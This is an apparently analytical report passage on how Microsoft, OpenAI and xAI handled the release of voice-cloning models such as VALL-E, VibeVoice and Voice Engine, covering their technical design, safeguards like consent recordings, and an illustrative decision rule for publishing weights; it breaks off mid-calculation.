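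ByteDance and Mistral both kept their encoders private after other developers had released complete cloning systems. F5-TTS had been public for five months when ByteDance released MegaTTS 3, and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS had been public for two months when Mistral released Voxtral. ByteDance had the stronger argument that its encoder still mattered, because MegaTTS 3 scored ten points higher than F5-TTS for English speaker similarity. Mistral was withholding a capability that Alibaba had already made available to anyone, including commercial users.

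## Microsoft's voice models: VALL-E withheld, VibeVoice released and withdrawn

Microsoft described its voice-cloning models VALL-E and VALL-E 2 in January 2023 and June 2024, but released neither. In August 2025 it published the weights of VibeVoice, which can also clone voices, then withdrew part of it within two weeks. In 2026 it was selling another voice-cloning model, MAI-Voice, to customers it had approved.

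### How VALL-E continues a voice

Before VALL-E, most text-to-speech systems predicted a spectrogram and were trained on at most about 600 hours of speech. These systems copied unfamiliar speakers poorly. For VALL-E, Wang and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict audio codes, as Alibaba later did with Qwen3-TTS.

They took the codes from EnCodec, an existing open-source program for compressing audio. EnCodec divides each second of sound into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each from a table of 1,024 entries. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later one corrects some of the error that remains. A three-second clip becomes

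3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 codes

Given the clip, its transcript and the new text, VALL-E continues the sequence of codes as if the speaker had gone on reading aloud.

Two models share this work. One predicts the first code of each frame in order, which also settles how fast the voice speaks. The other fills in the remaining seven codes one layer at a time, for all frames at once. Let x be the text, P the codes of the clip, P₁ its first layer, and c₁ to c₈ the eight layers of new codes. Together the two models estimate

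p(c₁, …, c₈ | x, P) = p(c₁ | x, P₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, P) × … × p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, P)

EnCodec then turns the codes back into sound. Both models need the clip. Hiding it from the first model only lowered the speaker-similarity score from 0.585 to 0.236.

The training data came from LibriLight, which contains 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. The recordings had no transcripts, so Wang and colleagues generated them with a speech recogniser and accepted its mistakes, expecting a wide variety of speakers to matter more than clean data.

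VALL-E imitated speakers fairly well in tests on LibriSpeech audiobook recordings. On a five-point scale, listeners gave VALL-E 4.38 for similarity to the speaker and gave real recordings of the same person 4.5. The computed similarity scores were further apart, at 0.580 for VALL-E and 0.754 for real speech, while the older open model YourTTS scored 0.337. VALL-E also copied the echo of a room and the emotion in a voice, such as anger, which could both be useful to an impersonator.

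VALL-E still sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words, and its word error rate was 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for real speech. It did worse on the VCTK dataset, whose speakers have many accents. Listeners rated its similarity on that dataset at 3.81, compared with 4.29 for real recordings. Only six people rated similarity, so these figures are approximate.

### What VALL-E 2 added

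VALL-E 2 made two changes to the way the first of these models generates codes.

The original VALL-E picked each code at random, in proportion to the probability the model gave it. This occasionally produced an unlikely code and garbled a word. Choosing only among the most probable codes is steadier, but the model can then get stuck repeating itself. VALL-E 2 uses "repetition-aware sampling" to avoid both problems:

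1. It draws a code from the most probable ones.
2. It checks how often that code has appeared in the last ten.
3. If the share is more than a tenth, it discards the code and draws again from the full range.

For a fair comparison, Microsoft retrained the original VALL-E on the same data as VALL-E 2. With one attempt at each LibriSpeech sentence, VALL-E had a word error rate of 3.1 per cent and VALL-E 2 had a rate of 1.5 per cent. The rate for real recordings was 1.6 per cent.

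The second change was to predict codes in groups. Groups of two halved the number of steps needed to produce the same speech, and the error rate on this test stayed at 1.5 per cent. Groups of eight were faster still, but the error rate rose to 4.2 per cent.

### The claim of human parity

Microsoft said that VALL-E 2 was the first system of its kind to reach "human parity", meaning that its cloned speech beat real recordings on word error rate and on listeners' ratings of naturalness and similarity. The *VALL-E 2* paper limits the claim to two speech datasets, LibriSpeech and VCTK.

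The following scores are for VALL-E 2 without grouped codes. "Real" means another genuine recording of the same speaker.

| Test and length of clip | Listeners' rating, VALL-E 2 | Listeners' rating, real | Computed similarity, VALL-E 2 | Computed similarity, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, one sentence | 4.61 | 4.13 | 0.643 | 0.779 |
| VCTK, 3 seconds | 4.42 | 4.47 | 0.447 | 0.623 |
| VCTK, 5 seconds | 4.28 | 4.53 | 0.487 | 0.679 |
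| VCTK, 10 seconds | 3.95 | 4.74 | 0.558 | 0.709 |

The claim is strongest for LibriSpeech, where listeners thought the clones sounded more like the clip than real recordings did. LibriSpeech was also the easier test because it comes from the same audiobook project as the training data, though with different speakers.

On VCTK, the clones came close to real speech only with three-second clips, where the version with groups of two matched it at 4.47. With ten-second clips, both versions scored well below real speech. Long clips make long sequences of codes, which Microsoft said were harder for the model to handle. Listeners still rated the clones slightly more natural than real speech, whatever the length of the clip.

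The computed similarity scores were below those of real speech in every row, and Microsoft left them out of its definition of parity. Some of the shortfall came from EnCodec. When Microsoft used it to compress and restore the real LibriSpeech recordings, without any cloning, their similarity dropped from 0.779 to 0.715.

Twenty native speakers of American English judged 40 LibriSpeech sentences and 60 from VCTK. Their judgments show that VALL-E 2 could produce very convincing short readings, but provide little evidence about longer or more emotional speech, or about whether a clone would fool someone who knew the speaker.

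### The ethics statement

In its ethics statement for VALL-E 2, Microsoft called the model "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to release it. It said its experiments assumed the user had agreed to be the target speaker. It added that a system used on other people's voices in the real world should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a model to detect synthetic speech.

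Microsoft listed impersonation and fooling voice-identification systems as risks, but it did not say they were why it had no plans to release the model. The Decoder claimed in its headline that Microsoft was afraid to release it, which may well be right but is an inference. Microsoft also never promised to release VALL-E 2 once it had consent checks and a detector.

The first VALL-E paper contained even less about release. Wang and colleagues mentioned the same risks and suggested that someone could build a detector, but they did not say they were withholding the model.

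The statement was still on Microsoft's VALL-E 2 page in July 2026. Microsoft's page for the wider VALL-E family repeats the conditions about consent and detection but omits the sentence about plans. The family includes VALL-E X, which can make a person appear to speak another language, and MELLE, which predicts spectrograms instead of codes. Microsoft had kept developing and describing the technology while withholding the best-known models. By 2026 it was also selling voice cloning based on a different model.

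### A public recipe

Much of what Microsoft used to build VALL-E was available to anyone who wanted to rebuild it. The recordings came from a public audiobook project, EnCodec was open source, and Wang and colleagues described the model's structure and training in detail. They used 16 Nvidia V100 chips, which a university or small company could afford to rent.

Microsoft retrained VALL-E for the 2024 comparison on Libriheavy, a transcribed collection of 50,000 hours of audiobooks. Listeners again rated its output close to real speech, which is evidence that the method worked more than once. This does not prove that outsiders could have done the same, because Microsoft's researchers had experience and probably code that outsiders lacked. But the researchers also found that VALL-E 2 performed nearly as well on LibriSpeech when trained on 10,000 hours as on 50,000. A developer with a fifth of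 the data could therefore have got most of the benefit, at least for audiobook speech.

Other researchers soon extended the method:

- **SPEAR-TTS (2023)** added an intermediate step between text and sound, which reduced the amount of transcribed speech it needed.
- **ELLA-V (January 2024)** tied each sound more closely to the text to prevent skipped and repeated words.
- **BASE TTS (February 2024)** enlarged the approach to a billion parameters and 100,000 hours of speech.
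- **VALL-T (2024)**, which *VALL-E R* (2024) describes among the successors to VALL-E, changed how the model keeps its place in the text.

These systems improved on VALL-E's design, so their results can't show how good an exact copy would have been. Publishing a paper also doesn't necessarily give the public anything to download, but working on these systems gave more people experience with the technique. Two of the researchers behind ELLA-V, Ziyang Ma and Xie Chen, later helped develop F5-TTS, which fills gaps in a spectrogram and so was not a reimplementation of VALL-E. Qwen3-TTS is closer to VALL-E.

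Microsoft published the method for building VALL-E but not the weights, which mainly hindered people who could not train a model themselves, the opportunists in Commey's formula. These people no longer needed VALL-E once other developers had published good voice-cloning models.

### VibeVoice as a podcast generator

Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025) presented it in *VibeVoice Technical Report* as a system for long conversations such as podcasts, with up to four speakers and 90 minutes of audio. They wrote that most existing systems for such conversations either were not open source or struggled with long recordings.

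The main obstacle was the length of the sequence. At EnCodec's rate of 600 codes per second, 90 minutes of speech would take 3.24 million codes. VibeVoice uses 7.5 frames per second and describes each with a list of continuous values, so the same audio takes

90 × 60 × 7.5 = 40,500 frames

The smaller VibeVoice model can handle about 65,000 tokens at once, which leaves room for the script.

Microsoft built VibeVoice on an open-weight language model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The user supplies a script and a recording of each speaker, which the language model processes. At each step, a smaller network refines random noise into the next frame of speech.

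VibeVoice can clone voices because users choose the recordings. Peng and colleagues tested two sizes, named 1.5B and 7B after the number of parameters in their language models. In long conversations, the 7B model scored 0.692 for speaker similarity, compared with 0.623 for a commercial model from ElevenLabs and 0.548 for the 1.5B model.

Twenty-four people also rated eight conversations for realism, expressiveness and overall preference. The 7B model averaged 3.76 out of five, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro speech preview at 3.66 and ElevenLabs at 3.40. Its lead over Google's model was small compared with the spread of individual ratings, and Google's model had to use its default voices.

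VibeVoice was probably about as good as VALL-E 2 at copying a voice. The smaller VibeVoice model scored slightly above F5-TTS for similarity on the English test used for both, and F5-TTS was roughly level with VALL-E 2 on LibriSpeech. This comparison is indirect, and VibeVoice made more word errors than F5-TTS. Still, while withholding VALL-E's weights, Microsoft had published a model with much the same ability to clone voices, which was the capability that had made VALL-E worrying.

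### Rules that the weights could not enforce

Microsoft released VibeVoice under the permissive MIT licence, but its model card listed some uses as out of scope. These included cloning a real person's voice without "explicit, recorded consent", passing off generated audio as a genuine recording, and live voice conversion on telephone or video calls. Copies of the card remain available with re-uploads of the model by other people, such as Vladiussion's *VibeVoice*.

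Microsoft also said that it had taken three precautions:

- The system automatically added a spoken disclaimer to every audio file.
- It added a watermark that listeners could not hear.
- Microsoft logged requests in a disguised form to look for patterns of abuse, and published summary statistics every quarter.

These precautions work better for a hosted service than for a downloadable model. People who run VibeVoice on their own computers can edit the software that adds the disclaimer, and they can use the model without having to send requests to Microsoft. The list of forbidden uses also depended on users choosing to obey it.

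### The withdrawal

Microsoft published the larger model's weights on 26 August 2025, a day after the initial release. According to *VibeVoice* (2025), the page for a backup copy of the software, on 4 September Microsoft deleted the 7B model from Hugging Face and removed the project from GitHub, a site for sharing code. It restored the GitHub page the next day without the code.

Microsoft said it had found "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and cited responsible use of AI as one of its guiding principles. It did not say what people had done with VibeVoice or how it had found out.

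In December 2025, the notice on Microsoft's page still said that the project would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", according to a copy kept by the GitHub user ivanrdg (2025) in *VibeVoice*. By May 2026, the notice on Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page said only that the company had removed the text-to-speech code. Microsoft didn't explain the change. It may have dropped the original condition because it could never have met it for people who already had the weights.

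The withdrawal was also incomplete, because Microsoft left the 1.5B weights on Hugging Face, where its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page was still online in August 2026. On GitHub, Microsoft still linked to those weights but marked the demonstration as disabled. In July, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face showed about 35,000 downloads of the model. The version Microsoft removed copied voices better in long conversations, but the smaller one could still clone a voice from a recording.

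The 7B model also remained available. LeeAeron explained in *VibeVoice 7B* that they had taken the weights from ModelScope, another model-sharing site, and uploaded them to Hugging Face. LeeAeron argued that the MIT licence allowed this and invited any rights holder who disagreed to file a complaint. Vladiussion copied the model from a different user.

Those two copies were downloaded only 64 and three times in a month, but people had other ways to get the model. The makers of the backup turned Microsoft's code into a package that users could install with a standard tool. On 6 September they announced that unofficial fine-tuning code was coming soon. Eric Bezzam later contributed *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, a version compatible with Hugging Face's Transformers library.

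Microsoft stopped distributing the larger VibeVoice model, which perhaps deterred some casual users, but the model remained available to anyone willing to search for a copy. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, still accepted the VibeVoice paper for an oral presentation in 2026.

### A release with preset voices

Microsoft was more careful with its next speech generator, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, which it published on 3 December 2025. The small model starts producing speech about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. Microsoft supplied the voices only in encoded form, partly to reduce the delay and partly, it said, "to mitigate deepfake risks". Users who wanted a different voice had to contact the team.

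Later that month Microsoft added voices in nine more languages and 11 English voice styles. ByteDance had placed much the same restriction on MegaTTS 3, and Mistral AI later did the same with Voxtral.

A copy of Microsoft's model card, *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, lists a speaker similarity of 0.695 for the model on LibriSpeech, compared with 0.643 for VALL-E 2, and word error rates of 2.0 and 2.4 per cent respectively. VALL-E 2's error rate is higher there than in its own paper, probably because the testers used a different speech recogniser.

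To run this test, Microsoft must have encoded the LibriSpeech speakers' voices, so it evidently had the component it withheld from users. If the scores are right, the complete system could copy a voice at least as well as VALL-E 2, and Microsoft had published all of it except the means of adding a voice. Withholding that component limited the harm the new model could do by itself, but did much less to limit voice cloning in general, because Microsoft was still offering VibeVoice-1.5B, which accepts any voice. The real-time model was nevertheless far more popular, with about 649,000 downloads on Hugging Face's counter in July 2026.

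In January 2026, Microsoft also published VibeVoice-ASR, which turns speech into text and so can't imitate anyone.

### Selling cloning to approved customers

Microsoft's third approach was to keep the weights private and sell voice cloning through its cloud service, Azure. Its Superintelligence team develops the MAI-Voice models for this purpose. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026), dated 2 April, describes an English-only model that can clone a voice from a clip of up to 120 seconds. MAI-Voice-2 followed on 2 June with 15 languages and a recommended clip length of 5 to 60 seconds.

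Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) sets out the steps for cloning a voice:

1. The customer applies for access, and Microsoft reviews the application.
2. If Microsoft approves, the customer can use the cloning interface.
3. The customer uploads a recording in which the speaker gives consent, along with the clip to copy.
4. The service creates a voice profile, and the customer can generate speech with it.

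Customers who don't want to clone anyone can use a library of licensed voices. Microsoft charges $22 per million characters, or around $1.20 for an hour of speech at about 900 characters a minute. That price would deter few people who want to use a cloned voice, and Microsoft relies on its approval process to keep out abusers.

The quality of MAI-Voice-2's speech appears to be very high. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) reports 2,222 comparisons between generated speech and human recordings, across 11 languages. Listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2 in 45.5 per cent of them and the human recording in 44 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. Microsoft ran the test itself and was advertising a product, but the claim is at least as bold as the one it made for VALL-E 2.

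The service also meets one of Microsoft's two conditions for real-world use of VALL-E 2, because it asks for the speaker's recorded consent. Neither MAI-Voice card mentions the other condition, a model to detect synthetic speech. Many of the uses Microsoft advertises, such as education, entertainment, accessibility and automated telephone systems, were already on its list of possible uses for VALL-E 2. Microsoft had decided not to turn VALL-E 2 into a product, but it was willing to sell much the same ability once it could choose the customers.

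Microsoft's claim that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible" with MAI-Voice-2 is too strong, because the system depends on reviewing applications and recordings. A customer could, for example, try to forge the consent statement with an open cloning model. The customer would still have to get past Microsoft's review, and Microsoft could close the account if it discovered the fraud, but it cannot cut off someone using VibeVoice at home.

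### Why one company took three routes

| Model | Date | Who can add a new voice |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | Microsoft |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | August 2025 | Anyone, with weights that Microsoft still distributes |
| VibeVoice-7B | August 2025 | Anyone, with an unofficial copy |
| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B | December 2025 | Microsoft, on request |
| MAI-Voice-2 | June 2026 | Approved customers with the speaker's recorded consent |

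Microsoft has not explained why it treated these models so differently, so any account of its reasons is an inference.

Different teams may have made different choices. This helps explain MAI-Voice, which came from a group that builds commercial products. It is a weaker explanation for VALL-E and VibeVoice. Those two projects had mostly different developers, but Furu Wei co-wrote both VALL-E papers and was the contact for VibeVoice, so at least one senior researcher knew both projects well.

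The intended use probably mattered more. Microsoft introduced VALL-E as a way to copy a stranger's voice from three seconds of audio, which suggests fraud. It introduced VibeVoice as a way to make podcasts, and cloning was just how users chose the speakers. A team thinking about podcasts could easily have paid less attention to impersonation, although Peng and colleagues did warn about it. MAI-Voice is for companies that want a voice for their brand or products, and Microsoft can reasonably ask these customers to apply and to obtain consent.

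The release of VibeVoice may also have been easier to justify because F5-TTS and other open cloning models were already available in August 2025, so one more would have seemed less dangerous than VALL-E had in January 2023. That would make VibeVoice a small example of a release cascade. But Peng and colleagues stressed what VibeVoice could do that other open models could not, and did not defend the release by pointing to the models already available.

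The theory of release cascades does not explain the withdrawal well. The open alternatives that existed on 25 August still existed on 4 September, so a company that cared only about the extra harm from its own model had little reason to change its mind. The misuse may have involved long, realistic conversations, which VibeVoice was unusually good at generating. In that case, the extra harm could have been greater than Microsoft expected. Without any details of the misuse, nobody outside the company can check this.

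A simpler explanation is that Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice because it expected to be blamed for misuse. Few people will hold Microsoft responsible if a fraudster uses F5-TTS, but VibeVoice carries the company's name. Withdrawing the model can reduce the blame even if the fraudster keeps his copy or switches to another model. Microsoft's notice is consistent with this explanation, since it referred to the company's own principles and to how people had used its tool. But if Microsoft was worried mainly about blame, it should also have removed the 1.5B model, and it didn't.

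Commercial interest is a weak explanation for Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice 7B. The free model could have taken customers from MAI-Voice, the company's paid service, but Microsoft left a smaller voice-cloning model online and released another free speech generator three months later.

Microsoft signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights ten months after the 7B VibeVoice model disappeared from its Hugging Face page. The company supports open weights as a policy but decides separately about each model, and it has become more cautious with voice models since August 2025.

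## OpenAI's Voice Engine: from private preview to restricted service

In March 2024, OpenAI announced that its Voice Engine model could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and that it would not release the model widely for the time being. A year later, news articles still described the tool as unreleased. In December 2025, however, the company began offering approved customers custom voices made from recordings, much as Microsoft does with MAI-Voice.

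### Cloned voices before the announcement

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022, shortly before Microsoft announced VALL-E. OpenAI says its staff tested an early version on public and private voice samples. In the summer of 2023, the company demonstrated the technology to senior policymakers and discussed the risks with them.

The public first heard Voice Engine in September 2023, through ChatGPT's voice mode. In November OpenAI released a text-to-speech API that used the same model and offered six voices. Professional actors had recorded a 15-second sample for each voice, and Voice Engine imitated the samples. Developers could make these voices read any text but could not upload samples of other people's voices.

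OpenAI was selling cloned voices four months before it announced that it could clone voices. Willison (2024), a software developer who had built a tool on OpenAI's API, was surprised to learn how the company had made them. ByteDance later set a similar limit on MegaTTS 3, but OpenAI's was stricter because it also kept the speech generator on its own computers.

### How Voice Engine works

OpenAI explained in June 2024 that it had trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts, so that the model learned which sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text. The training covered different voices, accents and styles of speech.

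Voice Engine needs a 15-second recording and its transcript to copy a person's voice. It then refines random noise into speech through what OpenAI calls a diffusion process, much as the open model F5-TTS does. OpenAI does not retrain or adjust the model for each speaker.

The F5-TTS paper describes the model's design and training in full, whereas OpenAI's explanation of Voice Engine takes three paragraphs and does not give the model's size, the amount of training data or any test scores. An outside team could not rebuild Voice Engine from it. Microsoft, by contrast, had published a detailed method for VALL-E but let nobody use the model.

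### The partners and their terms

OpenAI began private tests of Voice Engine with a small group of partners in late 2023 and described them in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024. Age of Learning, an education company, used the model to record lessons and to answer pupils in real time. HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, used it to translate videos while keeping the speaker's own voice. The model preserved accents, so a French speaker still had a French accent in English.

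The other partners worked in health and disability. Dimagi used the model to give community health workers feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox offered more natural voices to people who cannot speak. At Lifespan, an American health system, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. They used audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

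OpenAI set these conditions:

- Partners had to get explicit and informed consent from the original speaker.
- They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right.
- They had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated.
- They could not build a way for individual users to create their own voices.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio to trace recordings to their source, and monitored how partners used the model. With so few partners, it could know each of them and cut off any that broke the rules. For a broad release, it also wanted a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block voices that sounded too much like prominent people.

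The preview may have replaced a larger launch. BGR, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI had planned to add the tool to its API for 100 developers on 7 March 2024, under the name Custom Voices, and had set prices before postponing the release. If that is right, OpenAI was ready to sell voice cloning only weeks before it announced that the risks called for caution.

### An election year

Seven months before the US presidential election, OpenAI said that the risks of imitating voices were "especially top of mind in an election year". Fortune (2024) reported that New Hampshire authorities were investigating automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Thousands of voters had received the calls just before the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission had made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal in February, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual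 Generative Voice Engine*.

The November 2024 US election can explain only part of the delay, because Voice Engine was still in limited preview in March 2025.

OpenAI also encouraged four changes outside the company:

- Banks and others should stop using a person's voice as proof of identity.
- Governments and others should explore policies to protect people's voices.
- The public should learn what AI can do, including how it can deceive.
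- Developers should speed up work on tracing the origin of audio and video.

All four changes would help against any developer's cloning tool. A bank that recognises customers by voice is exposed to anyone with a good enough clone, and in March 2024 people could already download XTTS-v2 and OpenVoice or pay a start-up for cloning. OpenAI therefore had a reason to publicise the problem even if it never sold Voice Engine. It said it would decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale" after its small tests and discussions, but did not promise to wait for these changes.

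### The dispute over "Sky"

In May 2024 OpenAI faced criticism over Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices. Some users thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. On 20 May, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was pausing the voice. The company said that Sky was not an imitation and that the voice belonged to a different professional actress, whom it would not name for privacy reasons.

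Johansson responded publicly that evening. Altman then said that OpenAI had never intended Sky to resemble her and had cast the voice's actress "before any outreach" to Johansson, Fortune (2024) reported. He apologised for not communicating better. Two days later, OpenAI added more dates to its account, *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), including when Altman first approached Johansson.

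The order of events supports Altman's denial, but it does not rule out that OpenAI wanted a voice of that kind from the start.

The dispute raised a problem for the safeguards OpenAI had just proposed. Its terms for partners centred on the consent of the person whose voice was recorded, and OpenAI said it had hired that person. But Johansson's complaint was that the voice resembled hers, and another person's consent does not settle that. The no-go list might have helped, since OpenAI intended it to catch voices too similar to a prominent person's, however the customer had made them.

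OpenAI did not mention Sky when it explained Voice Engine in June, so the dispute's effect on its plans is unknown. It announced that GPT-4o, its new model that could speak directly, would use only preset voices at general release, and described this as consistent with its caution over Voice Engine.

### From preview to product

TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (6 March 2025) gave misuse and regulators' attention as likely reasons for the delay, and pointed out that consent rules are hard to enforce at scale.

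Two weeks later OpenAI released a new text-to-speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts. Developers could tell it how to speak, for example like a sympathetic customer service agent, but they could use only preset voices. OpenAI monitored the output to make sure it kept matching those presets. *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) also said OpenAI was exploring ways to let developers bring their own voices, within its safety standards. The research contributors to the release included James Betker, who had published the open voice-cloning model Tortoise in 2022.

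OpenAI launched support for custom voices "for eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, according to its API *Changelog* (2026). A week later, Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, described "broader access" to the feature, which suggests that some customers already had it. He presented it as a way for a company to give a support agent or brand avatar a distinctive voice, and did not mention the health and education projects of the 2024 preview.

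OpenAI has not said that Voice Engine runs this service. Salama says custom voices work with gpt-4o-mini-tts and two other models, and OpenAI built the gpt-4o-mini-tts line on the designs of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It is therefore possible that nobody outside the original partners ever used Voice Engine to clone a voice of their choice, although OpenAI now sells the capability it previewed under that name.

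### How a customer makes a voice from a recording

By October 2026 OpenAI was telling developers to follow these steps:

1. The customer contacts OpenAI's sales team, and OpenAI enables the feature if the customer is eligible.
2. The speaker records a set sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice" and gives consent for OpenAI to make a synthetic version. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages and rejects any recording that departs from it.
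3. The customer uploads a separate sample of the voice, lasting 60 seconds or less.
4. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings come from different speakers.
5. The customer receives a code for the new voice and uses it to generate speech.

An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way, which is enough for a company's products but far too few for an app that clones each user's voice. The limit therefore has much the same effect as the 2024 rule against letting individual users make their own voices.

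The check depends on having both recordings. Suppose a fraudster has a podcast clip of a politician. The politician has almost certainly never said OpenAI's sentence, so the clip can't serve as consent. If the fraudster reads the sentence himself, his voice won't match the clip. He could try to forge the sentence with an open model, but if that works, he already has a convincing clone and has much less need for Voice Engine.

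OpenAI's procedure also blocks some good uses. The young patient at Lifespan, the most sympathetic example in OpenAI's 2024 announcement, had lost her fluent speech, and her doctors worked from an old video. She might not have been able to read a fixed sentence aloud without mistakes in a voice that matched the video, so she would probably fail OpenAI's current test unless the company makes exceptions that its guide does not describe. An open model would need only the video.

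OpenAI keeps some oversight after a voice is created. A business can ask OpenAI not to store its data, but that option does not cover voice creation. According to OpenAI's guide, voices can also be revoked, after which they stop working.

### Voices from a description

On 16 October 2026 OpenAI gave all API customers a second way to create a voice, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The customer describes the voice in words, such as a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch and an American accent, and the system generates one without needing a recording. Creating a voice this way is free, and an organisation can have up to 100 such voices. They work only with GPT-Live-1, OpenAI's model for spoken conversation, which costs $0.05 a minute plus the cost of any other model it calls.

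This removes the most direct form of cloning, because the system never receives a recording of the person a customer might want to copy. A customer could still recreate the problem OpenAI had with Sky by changing the description until the voice sounded like a particular actress. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers not to request imitations of named people, public figures or fictional characters, and bans children's voices. Its *Service Terms* forbid using the tool to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent.

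The terms also exclude these voices from OpenAI's promise to cover customers' legal costs in certain disputes. If a company writes the description for its assistant's voice and an actress complains that the assistant sounds like her, the company may have to pay for its own defence.

### Competition from companies that sell cloning

OpenAI faced competition from commercial services as well as open models. When it previewed Voice Engine, several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some of them to the public. ElevenLabs later had a cloning service on general sale while OpenAI still restricted its own. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-realtime, a model for voice agents, and VentureBeat wrote that it would have to compete with ElevenLabs for business customers in a crowded market. OpenAI added custom voices less than four months later.

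Elon Musk's company xAI opened access further than OpenAI did. xAI's *Custom Voices*, a guide last updated in October 2026, invites users to upload a clip and start using the voice immediately. They can make 30 voices for free in xAI's web console. Only customers with an enterprise contract can create voices through the API, which requires nothing but the audio file. The guide does not mention a consent recording, although the console could include a check that the guide leaves out. xAI offers the service only in the United States, excluding Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data.

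| | OpenAI's preview, 2024 | OpenAI's custom voices, October 2026 | xAI's custom voices, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can clone a voice | A small group of partners | Eligible customers | Console users in the US outside Illinois |
| Sample | 15 seconds | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 120 seconds |
| Consent | The partner obtains it from the speaker | The speaker records a set sentence, and the voices must match | No recording mentioned |
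| Limit on voices | None published | 20 per organisation | 30 per team |

Services like these probably put more pressure on OpenAI to sell voice cloning than open models did. A company that wants a branded voice for its telephone line needs a reliable service that works with the rest of its system. If OpenAI does not offer one, the company can go to ElevenLabs, and may take the rest of its voice business there. If it downloaded F5-TTS instead, it would have to do much more work itself. Salama's examples are aimed at such customers, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* again advertised custom voices in September 2026.

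That pressure gave OpenAI a reason to sell access to Voice Engine but not to publish its weights. OpenAI could match what ElevenLabs offered while running the model itself, which let it check consent and charge for the speech. If it had published the weights, customers could have run the model themselves and stopped paying.

OpenAI has kept the weights closed, both for Voice Engine and for the models now used for custom voices. It also still restricts cloning, so a member of the public cannot upload a stranger's voice and get a copy. But it has widened access from a few chosen partners in 2024 to any business it considers eligible. Neither Salama nor the guide explains what makes a business eligible.

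OpenAI has adopted the speaker check, one of the two safeguards it wanted before a broad release. Its guide does not describe the other, a no-go list, and Salama's announcement does not discuss whether banks had stopped relying on customers' voices. OpenAI could reply that it set those conditions for a broad release, and that a service for selected businesses is still narrow.

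## Why rivals' releases did not change these decisions

Rivals' releases reduced the harm that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft could prevent by keeping weights private, but they did much less to weaken the companies' other reasons for keeping them private. The main ones were probably income from selling access and, for voice models, fear of blame.

### A decision rule

The rule below is an illustration, and there is no evidence that any developer uses it. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights only if

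A − L − E − wH(1 − s) > 0

The letters stand for:

- **A**, the gain from adoption, such as goodwill, free research by outsiders and new users who later buy something else
- **L**, the sales the developer would lose
- **E**, the expected legal and reputational cost
- **H**, the harm the release would enable if nothing comparable were public
- **w**, the weight the developer gives to that harm
- **s**, the share of H that open equivalents already enable, from 0 to 1

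A rival's release raises s directly. Suppose that wH is 4 and that the release raises s from 0 to 0.9. These numbers, like all those in the examples that follow, are invented. A company that sells access to its model might have A = 2, L = 5 and E = 1. Before the rival's release its total is

2 − 5 − 1 − 4 = −8

Afterwards the last term shrinks to 0.4 and the total is −4.4, so the company keeps its weights closed. The same calculation gives different results for a laboratory with no product to protect.

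| Developer | A | L | E | Total at s = 0 | Total at s = 0.9 | Decision after the rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of access | 2 | 5 | 1 | −8 | −4.4 | Stays closed |
| Laboratory with no product | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.6 | Publishes |
| The same laboratory, with more to fear from lawsuits or bad publicity | 2 | 0 | 3 | −5 | −1.4 | Stays closed |

The rival's release raises every total by 3.6, but it changes only one decision. The laboratory that publishes had kept its model closed because of the harm, since its A − L − E was 1. For the other two developers, A − L − E was already negative, so they would have kept even a harmless model closed. A rise in s can change a decision only if the developer would have published a harmless model.

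The rule does not account for publishing being irreversible, which is a reason to wait when the total is barely positive. If the laboratory required a total of at least 1 before publishing, 0.6 would not be enough.

### When a rival's release also changes sales and adoption

In these examples only s changes. A rival's release can also change A and L, as it probably did for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Once a rival publishes a good model, customers who want to run one themselves can do so. A closed developer will lose some of these customers whether or not it publishes its own weights, so publishing would lose it fewer additional sales. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by a London law firm, adds that customers who pay by the token may reach a point where owning the hardware is cheaper. The firm thinks that point is nearer than people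 assume for simpler work, and gets closer each month as open models catch up. Publishing may also bring a larger gain in adoption once rivals do it, because a company that publishes nothing could lose developers' attention to them.

Suppose OpenAI saw little danger in a model of gpt-oss's class, so that wH was only 0.5. With A = 2, L = 5 and E = 1, it starts at −4.5. If open rivals raise A to 4 and cut L to 2, the total becomes

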